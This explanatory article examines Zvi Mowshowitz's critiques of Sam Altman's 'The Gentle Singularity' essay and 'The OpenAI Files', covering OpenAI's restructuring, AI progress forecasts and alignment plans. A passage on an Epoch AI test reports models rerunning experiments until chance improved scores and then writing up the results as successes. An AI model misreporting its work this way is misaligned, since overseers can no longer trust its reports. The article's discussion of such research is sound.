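# Zvi Mowshowitz on Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" and "The OpenAI Files", June 2025

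## What did Zvi Mowshowitz publish about OpenAI in June 2025, and what was the background?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2025 he responded there to two documents about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The first was *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay dated 10 June in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AI far beyond human ability is close and that people will adapt to it as it comes. The second was *The OpenAI Files*, a website that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published on 18 June. It collects complaints about how Altman and his colleagues have run the company. Nolan (2025) described it in the *Fortune* article *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* as a report on Altman's leadership and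 on safety failures inside the lab.

Altman asks readers to expect the largest technological change in history to go smoothly, and OpenAI is one of the few companies that might bring it about. How far readers should believe him depends partly on his argument and partly on his record, so the two documents are relevant to each other.

Altman opens "The Gentle Singularity" with the line "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can come back out. The takeoff is the stretch of accelerating AI progress that leads to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The singularity is a period in which AI drives change so fast that people can no longer predict what follows. Most accounts of a takeoff rely on a loop in which a system improves itself, becomes better at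 improving itself, and repeats this through many rounds. The idea is contested. Harris's description of the loop comes from a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the singularity hypothesis. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend.

### Mowshowitz and his method

Before he wrote about AI, Mowshowitz earned a mathematics degree from Columbia, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, and worked at the trading firm Jane Street. He now mainly publishes a weekly round-up of AI news, numbered "AI #1" and upwards, with separate posts on topics he thinks need more room. The posts also appear as audio and on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members worried about AI risk long before the general public did. The audio feed, *LessWrong posts by zvi*, lists thirteen posts between 8 and 27 October 2025, on subjects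 from OpenAI's web browser to environmental permitting. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution introduced him as "a fellow AI obsessive" in *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode from the same period as the two June posts. It was his ninth appearance on the show, a record for a guest.

Mowshowitz writes so much, so fast, that he does little reporting of his own. He mostly reads a text and argues with it, quoting a passage and answering it underneath, often adding what other people have posted about the same lines. For podcasts, he lists the speaker's claims as top-level bullet points, usually in paraphrase, and puts his replies in nested bullet points. The format makes his arguments easy to check because the words he objects to are right there. It also leads him to focus on individual sentences, so a reader who wants the other side's best case will need to go to the original.

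Mowshowitz criticises Altman's optimism from a settled position that superintelligence is very dangerous. In June 2025 he put the risk of catastrophe "a lot higher" than Elon Musk's estimate of 20 per cent. In an October 2025 post he wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence, probably everyone on the planet will die, and that nobody should build it until that risk is very low. He had by then signed a public statement to that effect from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology.

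Money is a less likely source of bias. In *OpenAI #16* (April 2026), Mowshowitz disclosed that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He thought it was an obviously excellent investment but declined to avoid both the appearance and the risk of bias. He also does not reliably side with OpenAI's opponents. In June 2025 he called Anthropic's public communications on AI regulation "profoundly disappointing", and in the April 2026 post he judged Altman's account of his falling-out with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

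### The two posts

Mowshowitz published *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman's essay, in the same month that the essay appeared. The reply has eleven headed parts and works through the essay from the first line to the closing wish. Mowshowitz begins by thanking Altman for sharing his thinking, much of which he considered good. He then objects that Altman is trying to persuade people that everything will be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". The rest of the reply is Mowshowitz's own argument.

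His coverage of *The OpenAI Files* is much shorter. On 19 June, in the first half of that week's round-up, he wrote that he was considering a separate post on the Files. He instead covered them in the second half, *AI #121 Part 2* (2025), which he published on 20 June, two days after the Files came out. The post takes its subtitle from the Files, but only one of its 23 sections is about them. That section takes up about six and a half minutes of the 78-minute audio version.

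That section contains very little of Mowshowitz's own analysis. He told readers that the Files mostly compiled known scandals, and were useful for anyone who had missed some or wanted something to send to a friend. He said a few details were new even to him but did not change his overall picture. He included a graphic of four rival companies, among them Anthropic and Musk's xAI, with their valuations and quotations about OpenAI's leadership. For the allegations, he reproduced a thread by Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who also writes about AI risk, listing what Anthropic's chatbot Claude had picked out of the site for him. Mowshowitz did not go through the list item by item, as he had with Altman's essay.

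Wiblin deliberately left out OpenAI's plan to change its legal form, which he had covered before and called the bigger issue. A newcomer needs that history to understand either document.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) benefits humanity. In an April 2026 *New Yorker* profile of Altman, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that the articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legally binding duty, that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to work there. Mowshowitz concludes that the promise of being the good guys was a key selling point,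 perhaps the main one, and made the company much cheaper to start.

Training large AI models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019, as Altman became chief executive, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept control, and the company's operating agreement placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

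According to Farrow and Marantz, Holden Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit, and notes from the time show that he voted against the conversion. The minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI disputes this account. It gave the reporters the minutes and said several employees recall Karnofsky abstaining. Karnofsky is the brother-in-law of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 with his sister Daniela and other colleagues to found Anthropic.

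The nonprofit board used its power once, unsuccessfully. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Altman has said he was ready to accept the decision until others fought back. Farrow and Marantz describe him flying home that day and setting up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". About 90 per cent of the staff backed a threat to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, its largest investor, and within five days Altman was chief executive again.

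People still disagree about what that support meant. OpenAI's lawyers have called it outrageous to suggest that the staff acted for money. A former employee who signed the letter responds that some signers had millions of dollars at stake in a share sale under way at the time, and that many colleagues did not trust Altman but thought the company would not survive otherwise.

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, oversaw a review of the affair by an outside law firm. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and it released no full report. Mowshowitz, relying on the *New Yorker* account, calls the investigation "mostly fake". Altman told the reporters he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the situation called that a lie.

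After this, investors reportedly wanted a structure in which a nonprofit board could not do the same. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would hold shares but give up control. Former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups objected, and Musk was already suing OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could each block the change.

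On 5 May 2025 OpenAI partly backed down and promised that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it was unclear how much this conceded. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would be able to fire the new corporation's directors. This was a real power, but those directors would have to weigh profit against the mission, whereas the old agreement had put the mission first. Legal scholars could also find no case of a court holding a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its public purpose. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had put in $30 billion with a right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring fell through, and its finance chief said that nothing had really changed from SoftBank's point of view. When the Files came out, about six weeks after OpenAI's promise, two attorneys general had yet to decide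 on the restructuring.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the corporation's directors. Bonta reached a parallel agreement for California. On safety, the attorneys general restored on paper much of what the May plan would have given up. It is unclear whether the foundation will use its powers, because Farrow and Marantz found in April 2026 that all but one of its directors also sat on the corporation's board, which they were supposed to oversee. Jennings had given the foundation a year to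 raise the number of directors from outside that board to two.

The profit caps are gone. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no upper limit on their return, and the foundation has a 26 per cent stake instead of its claim on everything above the caps. Mowshowitz has called this "the second largest theft in human history" and says investors got the uncapped profits "in exchange for nothing", though he also describes the old structure as unsustainable in practice. "Nothing" looks too strong, because 26 per cent was worth $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation OpenAI had reached that month, and the foundation keeps its share even if the company never grows enough for any cap to have mattered. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

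Still, the claim the nonprofit gave up would be worth most if OpenAI builds superintelligence and earns unprecedented sums. Someone who thinks that unlikely should probably regard the exchange as reasonable, or even generous. But Altman said publicly in June 2025 that superintelligence was close, and by his forecast the nonprofit gave up a great deal.

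## Will superintelligence arrive gently, with people adapting as it comes?

Altman's forecasts about the pace of AI progress have done well so far. His reasons for thinking people will cope are weaker, and Mowshowitz's main objections to them are sound. But Mowshowitz quotes the essay selectively, and a few of his replies work only because of what he left out.

Altman argues largely from recent experience. He thinks that AI came close to general human ability between 2020 and 2025, and that those years felt far less strange to live through than they would have sounded in 2020. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least anyone expects. People were amazed that a chatbot could write a beautiful paragraph, then wondered when it could write a novel.

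He expects this to continue because he sees progress as one smooth exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Exponential curves do have this property. A quantity that grows at a constant rate r multiplies by e^(rh) over any h years, whenever they begin. Someone who saw a tenfold improvement in the last five years should expect another in the next five, and if the last one was manageable, perhaps the next one will be too.

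Altman names three feedback loops that drive AI progress. In the first, researchers use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning an early form of AI building better AI. In the second, revenue from AI pays for data centres, which run better AI, which brings in more revenue. In the third, once people have built the first million humanoid robots, those robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses.

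Altman admits that "whole classes of jobs" will go. But he thinks the world will get rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never afford before, and that people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to people today.

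History gives some support to the idea of a gentle arrival. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, was sympathetic to the idea because important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory into the market and raise productivity, which gives people time to adjust. It also warned that Altman is hardly a disinterested observer, and described his essay as partly an answer to Dario Amodei's warnings about mass unemployment.

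### How have the dated forecasts done?

Altman wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work" (agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). He wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. The statement about agents described a year already half over, and he hedged the 2027 prediction more than the 2026 one. Mowshowitz called the predictions bold, but with the qualification that this depends on the "may" and on what would count as a novel insight or a real-world task.

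Altman was right about agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them, and estimates the length of task that the best models complete half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives that length as about 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the subject, but the measurements are METR's.

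He was also right about novel insights, by a wide margin. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

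Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it counts as a "novel insight" under any sensible definition. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked the logic.

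People have had more trouble understanding the proof than verifying it, and mathematicians knew it was right while they were still working out how to explain it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, it reduced the result to thirteen hypotheses but did not yet prove any of them outright.

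The robot forecast isn't due until the end of 2027, and the evidence is mixed. The robotics company Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had not been in before. The tasks included folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. That's fast progress, but few people would keep a helper who failed at almost half their chores, and these are the company's own results.

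Sales are growing quickly too. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives an estimate of 16,500 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of them Chinese, which is more than four times as many as a year earlier. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Counterpoint Research puts the total for the year so far above 38,000, with most of the recent growth in theme parks, shops and public venues. The headline of The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) may well prove right. Robots already do some tasks in real homes and warehouses, so Altman's forecast has come true on a loose reading. It is still open whether a robot will do ordinary work dependably in unfamiliar places, as a stricter reading requires.

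The loop in which robots build robots has barely begun. A million humanoids is about 26 times the 2026 total so far, and robots that entertain theme park visitors are far from being able to run a mine.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

This loop matters most for whether the takeoff is gentle, because it could speed up every other change. When Altman published the essay, the public evidence for it was modest. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding agent that proposed changes to its own code one at a time, retested itself after each, and archived the working versions to build on. Over 80 generations, it raised its score on a standard coding test from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent changed only the code around its language model, not the model itself.

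Altman instead cited scientists who say that AI makes them "two or three times more productive". The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't then be two or three times higher too. When someone asked why they would be, he answered "Supply and demand." Mowshowitz put the question to o3-pro, an OpenAI model, and passed on reasons from its answer why wages might not rise that much. Contracts and institutional pay scales hold wages in place, employers keep part of the gain, more people enter the field, and some of the saved time goes to other things. The result might be a 10 per cent raise that comes years late.

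That is a good answer to Hanson. His test is also doubtful because funders may want a fixed amount of research. If so, doubling what each scientist produces would mean they need fewer scientists, and pay could even fall. But explaining why wages would stay flat doesn't show that productivity doubled. Altman offered only people's impressions of their own productivity, which are weak evidence.

METR published better evidence in November 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) describes the limits of this evidence in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building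 AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

AI on its own does much worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe testing whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had not seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed down training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real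 improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then wrote up the results as if their methods had worked. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had evidently memorised the human method and still could not fully match it.

This test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving. Still, the two studies are compatible, because people at Anthropic make progress considerably faster with AI, but AI can't yet do the whole job alone. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) reviews several self-improvement systems and similarly concludes that AI now does much of the work, but people still choose the goals, the tests and the budget. The blogger also notes that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted by May 2026, and that OpenAI aims for a fully automated AI researcher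 by March 2028. "Larval" was a fair description in 2025 but may now understate the progress.

Mowshowitz thinks the larval stage of recursive self-improvement is nearly over. In 2025 he summed up Altman's timeline as "AI 2028", a joke about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a very fast takeoff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that progress was running several months ahead of that scenario, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of them, so his timeline depends on the evidence that is hardest to judge.

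### Does a smooth curve mean a gentle one?

If METR's estimate is about right, it undermines Altman's reassurance, which depends on a constant growth rate. If ability improved tenfold over one period, doubling the rate would bring a hundredfold improvement over the next equal period, because doubling the rate squares the improvement. At METR's lower figure of 1.4 times the rate, the improvement would be about 25-fold. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure intelligence on such a simple scale, but people who coped with the last five years may face a much larger change in the next five. Altman also says that progress "will keep accelerating", and if he means that the growth rate will rise, his own claim implies that past experience is a poor guide.

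Mowshowitz's objection would apply even if AI progressed at a constant rate. Altman finds it reassuring that the world is "much less weird than it seems like it should be" with superintelligence so close. Mowshowitz replies that the world will look strange only once superintelligence is actually built, and he calls the present "the calm before the storm". This seems right, because AI capabilities can improve smoothly and still reach a point where the consequences change abruptly. If AI can do nine-tenths of a job, the person who does the rest may be worth more than before, but once it can do the whole job, that person may no longer be able to sell their work.

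He also denies that people are used to AI. He says he had not found time to work out what OpenAI's o3 could do, and thinks most people get used to these systems by ignoring most of what they can do. He believes this is why there were so few AI scams and so little extra productivity in mid-2025. This objection actually supports Altman's case, because if people are slow to use what they have, a sudden advance in the laboratory reaches everyone else gradually. That kind of delay made earlier technologies manageable. The protection would weaken once AI agents could find the uses themselves and offer their services directly to employers.

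Two of Mowshowitz's replies here are unfair. In one, he responds to Altman's prediction that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different". Altman's reason was that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz joked that people did those things in 1000 BCE, so Altman was only predicting that people will be alive. But Altman begins his next paragraph, which Mowshowitz doesn't quote, by predicting that other important parts of life in that decade will probably be "wildly different" from anything in the past. He was not claiming that little would change, so the objection fails.

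Mowshowitz also quotes the prediction that the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable" and says he has "no idea where this expectation is coming from". Altman explains it in the next sentences, pointing to the smooth curve and the comparison with 2020. Mowshowitz argues quite effectively against that explanation in his remarks about the calm before the storm, but he should not have written as though Altman gave none.

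### Can people adapt to better minds?

Altman says that people can adapt to "almost anything". Mowshowitz drops the "almost" and objects that nobody adapts to decapitation, to losing the resources they need to live, or to a sufficiently more capable competitor. These examples don't refute what Altman wrote, because "almost" allows for exceptions. But Altman still needs a reason to think that superintelligence isn't one of those exceptions, and the fact that people have adapted to lesser things isn't such a reason.

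Altman's main example is the industrial revolution, and Mowshowitz's objection is strongest here. Earlier machines were tools that let people do more. Power looms put weavers out of work, but people could still do intellectual work, and the new jobs required it. Superintelligence would by definition be better at nearly all intellectual work, and robots would take over the manual work, so AI would also do any new kinds of jobs that appeared.

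Neither man discusses economists' standard reply that people could keep working even if AI is better at everything, as long as there isn't enough AI to go round. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs one, because an hour of her time is worth more in court. This is a serious argument, and scarcity may well protect many jobs during a transition. But although it is the best economic defence of Altman's optimism about jobs, it conflicts with his prediction that AI will be abundant, with robots building robots and "intelligence too cheap to meter". Even if AI stays scarce, the argument guarantees only that people will have something to trade, and the wage could be too low to live on.

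Mowshowitz replaces Altman's line about whole classes of jobs disappearing with an ellipsis, so a reader of his post alone could wrongly think that Altman had overlooked unemployment. Mowshowitz does later discuss the hope that a richer world will find new policies. His objection still holds despite the omission, because admitting that many existing jobs will go does not explain why people rather than AI would fill the new ones.

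### What chess suggests about the merge

Altman also hopes for what he calls the merge, in which humans and AI slowly join together, for example through brain-computer interfaces. He expects that "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'". Mowshowitz answers with the history of chess. At first people beat computers. Then computers beat people, but for a short time a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Eventually the person added nothing. If every kind of work goes the same way, the human part of a merged person will add nothing either.

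He thinks medical diagnosis is approaching the point that chess has reached, and that a doctor is "arguably already a net negative" when rejecting the AI's opinion. That claim is narrower than the chess result because it covers only cases where the doctor and the AI disagree. Anyone who overrules a more accurate adviser will usually make things worse. The doctor may still help in other ways, for instance by examining the patient or noticing a symptom the AI can't observe.

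AI research seems to be at the middle stage of the chess story. Anthropic's researchers got much faster with AI, and Owen and Bye's models did poorly without people. Mathematics may be further along, since OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results. But Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. Chess may have reached its final stage unusually easily, because the rules never change and everybody agrees on who won. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, and it can take years to learn whether they chose well.

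So the chess example is weak evidence of how long the middle stage will last in other fields. It is better evidence of the eventual outcome, because an AI that is far better at nearly all intellectual work would presumably be better at choosing questions too. A faster connection between brain and machine wouldn't help if the brain had nothing useful to send. People might still plug in for pleasure, or to understand what the machines were doing, but they couldn't count on it to keep them competitive.

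Chess also supports Altman. People still want to watch two humans play, which is why, as Mowshowitz says, the players have to be "fully unplugged". Altman makes the general point in a passage that Mowshowitz leaves out. He says people have a lasting advantage over AI because "we are hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. This is the best answer in Altman's essay to the objection about jobs. Mowshowitz grants part of it when he says that AI will do everything better except where a thing "doesn't count unless a human does it".

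It is unclear how many people could live on work of that kind. Most people who play chess don't earn a living from it, and audiences tend to gather around a few stars. Care, teaching and live performance might employ far more, if customers insist on a human. But the customers would need money, and if AI does most other work, most income will go first to whoever owns the AI. The human-only economy would then depend on those owners spending freely or on governments sharing out the proceeds. Altman writes that a richer world could "seriously entertain new policy ideas", but he doesn't name any.

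## Does Altman's essay offer a plan for making superintelligence safe?

Altman outlines a plan but leaves out the hardest part, which is how to get a superintelligent system to do what people want. Mowshowitz is right to press him on this. His charge that the plan contradicts itself is weaker, and he went beyond the evidence in accusing Altman of lying about the worst case. By December 2026 Altman was calling for limits on how far AI may improve itself, a precaution the essay doesn't mention.

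### The two steps and the social media example

Near the end of the essay, Altman gives a two-step plan, which he introduces with "The best path forward might be something like". The first step is to solve the alignment problem, meaning that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" that society must decide on, and he wants the world to start discussing those bounds soon. He expects some things to go really wrong, but he thinks society is resilient and will learn quickly.

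Altman has a good reason for putting alignment first. Hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT, and he warns earlier in the essay that even a small misalignment, multiplied across all of them, could do great harm. But OpenAI and its rivals keep releasing stronger models while still working on alignment.

Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which shows that AI can predict what people want and still harm them. The algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling because they predict what a person wants in the next few seconds, and they exploit something in the brain that overrides what the person wants in the long run. Someone who opens an app for two minutes and looks up an hour later may regret the hour even if they enjoyed each video.

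Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought Altman's essay described the wrong problem. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Lifland said his main worry was that nobody would be able to align superintelligence with any goal, not that people could align it only with short-term ones. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, replied that Altman was "wildly optimistic" but had chosen the right target, because anyone who can give an AI a long-term goal must also be able to give it a goal at all. Lifland answered that Altman's example still gave the wrong impression.

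Ladish seems right about Altman's definition, and Lifland seems right about his example of social media feeds. The engineers who built the feeds chose what to maximise, and the feeds maximised it. With superintelligence, the fear is that engineers will choose one goal and the system will end up with another, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Mowshowitz adds that social media feeds are clearly aligned to the companies that run them. He says everyone knows how to build a feed that serves users better and why the companies don't. This makes the example awkward for Altman, because a company that had solved the technical problem could still decide that serving its users' long-term interests cost too much.

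### Is there a method for the first step?

"The Gentle Singularity" offers no plan for making superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz asks how anyone is supposed to solve alignment, "especially if this has to survive wide distribution". Wide distribution makes the problem harder because many more people will try to make the system misbehave, and some will succeed. He accepts that a plan wasn't the point of the essay, but he thinks the singularity can stay gentle only if somebody finds the right answers.

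A short essay doesn't need to include a research programme, and OpenAI had described parts of one elsewhere. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing weaker systems first and learning from them, so that the world would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". This method works for finding faults as long as the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones. It helps less if a danger first appears when a system is already more capable than the people checking it.

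Altman was more open about the lack of a known way to align superintelligence in 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he did not think anyone had "yet discovered a way to align a super powerful system". "The Gentle Singularity" calls alignment a serious challenge but doesn't say that no known method would work.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" said in April 2026 that the company's alignment team was one of its largest research programmes and had some of the most computing power. The team looks for deceptive behaviour and monitors models' written reasoning, among other things. Mowshowitz replied that this work was worthwhile but mostly improved present and near-future systems. He did not think OpenAI was seriously pursuing a strategy that could work for superintelligence. So the two mainly disagree about whether methods developed on today's models will carry over to much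 stronger ones, which nobody can yet test directly.

### Can AI serve everyone and leave each user free?

Mowshowitz calls Altman's plan contradictory. He asks how users can be free to do as they like with an AI if every AI acts towards what people collectively want. He imagines a feed so well matched to one person's true preferences that they use it too much, or never feel a push to make new friends. That feed would be aligned with the user but perhaps not with what people collectively want.

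The two aims do conflict in cases like this, but "contradictory" is too strong. Most people want to live in a society where individuals can do as they please within limits, and laws already set such limits, as Altman's "broad bounds" would. The more serious weakness is that he doesn't suggest where any of the bounds should be, which is what most of the difficult decisions are about.

Altman has at least thought about how to find out what people want. Fortune (2024) describes his thought experiment in which an AI talks to each person for a couple of hours about their values and concludes that it "can't make everybody happy all the time". Such a system could collect opinions in far more detail than an election does, but someone would still have to decide whose wishes to override when they conflict. If the AI decided, people would need to have aligned it already, so the thought experiment can't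 replace the first step.

### Would spreading the power keep people in charge?

Mowshowitz also asks how a world with widespread superintelligence would avoid "inevitable gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over society as AI takes over the roles that gave them that influence. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, the institutions have less reason to serve people.

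This can happen without any AI rebelling. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for a human manager, and the second company would then have to do the same or close. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore voters than one that depends on taxes on wages. These changes also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power find it harder to win political fights, including those over how to share the economic gains.

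This is a serious problem for Altman's second step, which guards against one person or company seizing control. Spreading AI widely doesn't stop the competition that pushes people aside, and may intensify it, because no company or country could then slow down without falling behind.

But "inevitable" goes beyond what Kulveit and colleagues showed. People might keep their influence if they owned a large share of the AI economy, or if each of them had an AI that reliably represented their interests. Aligned AI could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them coordinate to resist it. These protections would depend on governments continuing to enforce people's ownership and political rights after they no longer needed people's labour. Mowshowitz expects that the elite in a very rich world would treat less fortunate people rather well, though he adds that nothing would force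 them to.

The obvious alternative, keeping superintelligence in a few hands, has its own dangers. Altman said in September 2025 that everyone becoming much more powerful scared him far less than a small number of people doing so, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's interview on Tucker Carlson Show*. Mowshowitz doesn't say in his post which arrangement he would prefer, so his objection shows that wide distribution isn't enough for safety, but not that concentration would be safer.

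His argument is stronger when he asks why anyone would share this power voluntarily. People in the industry and in government often say that America must win the AI race, which is hard to reconcile with keeping superintelligence from being concentrated in one country. Cheap access wouldn't be enough to spread the power either, because a company that sells everyone access to its model still decides what the model will do and can cut customers off.

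### Should society answer the hard questions?

Altman writes that the sooner the world starts a conversation about the bounds society should set for AI, the better. Mowshowitz replies that Altman had a chance to begin that conversation and instead told everyone else "you first". He also doubts that society can discuss these questions seriously, and asks what "society" will mean once the most capable minds are AIs.

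Altman could have proposed some bounds without imposing them, though proposing none is better than the head of an AI company announcing that he would set them himself. The commentator Matt Yglesias made a similar complaint about economic policy, and wished Altman would name the new ideas he thought a richer world should consider.

Mowshowitz imagined Altman replying that some choices force people to trade something they hold sacred against something else, and that anyone who takes a side invites attack. The attack is much worse if the public can't yet see that the choice is unavoidable. Mowshowitz called this "actually a strong argument". He added, still on Altman's behalf, that if people become much richer and remain in control, they can discuss these choices later, with superintelligent help.

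This works fairly well for taxes and welfare, since a government can correct a bad benefit scheme, but it works badly for control over AI. People have to decide how much authority to give AI systems before the systems are powerful enough to keep it, and becoming rich later won't help if they get that wrong. Mowshowitz makes a related objection, asking how people would enforce a new social contract against superintelligence. A commenter on his post sympathised with avoiding talk of such trade-offs but thought Altman had written as though they didn't exist.

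### The remark about the worst case

In the same month as the essay, Altman appeared on his brother Jack's podcast. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, published in his round-up of 20 June, Altman said that if something goes wrong with superintelligence, "it's because the world didn't change much". Mowshowitz called this "patently insane" and wrote that Altman was lying. He could not believe that anyone who expected real superintelligence thought the worst possible outcome was disappointment, and he said the wider context of the interview made the remark look worse.

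Mowshowitz set it beside a line from 2015, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a blog post that year, which Mowshowitz later quoted from the *New Yorker* profile, Altman explained how this might happen. He thought an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal was more probable than an evil one.

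Altman was still giving such warnings in 2023. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...* (Bove, 2023) quotes him describing the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". That May he told a Senate subcommittee, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (Fortune, 2023).

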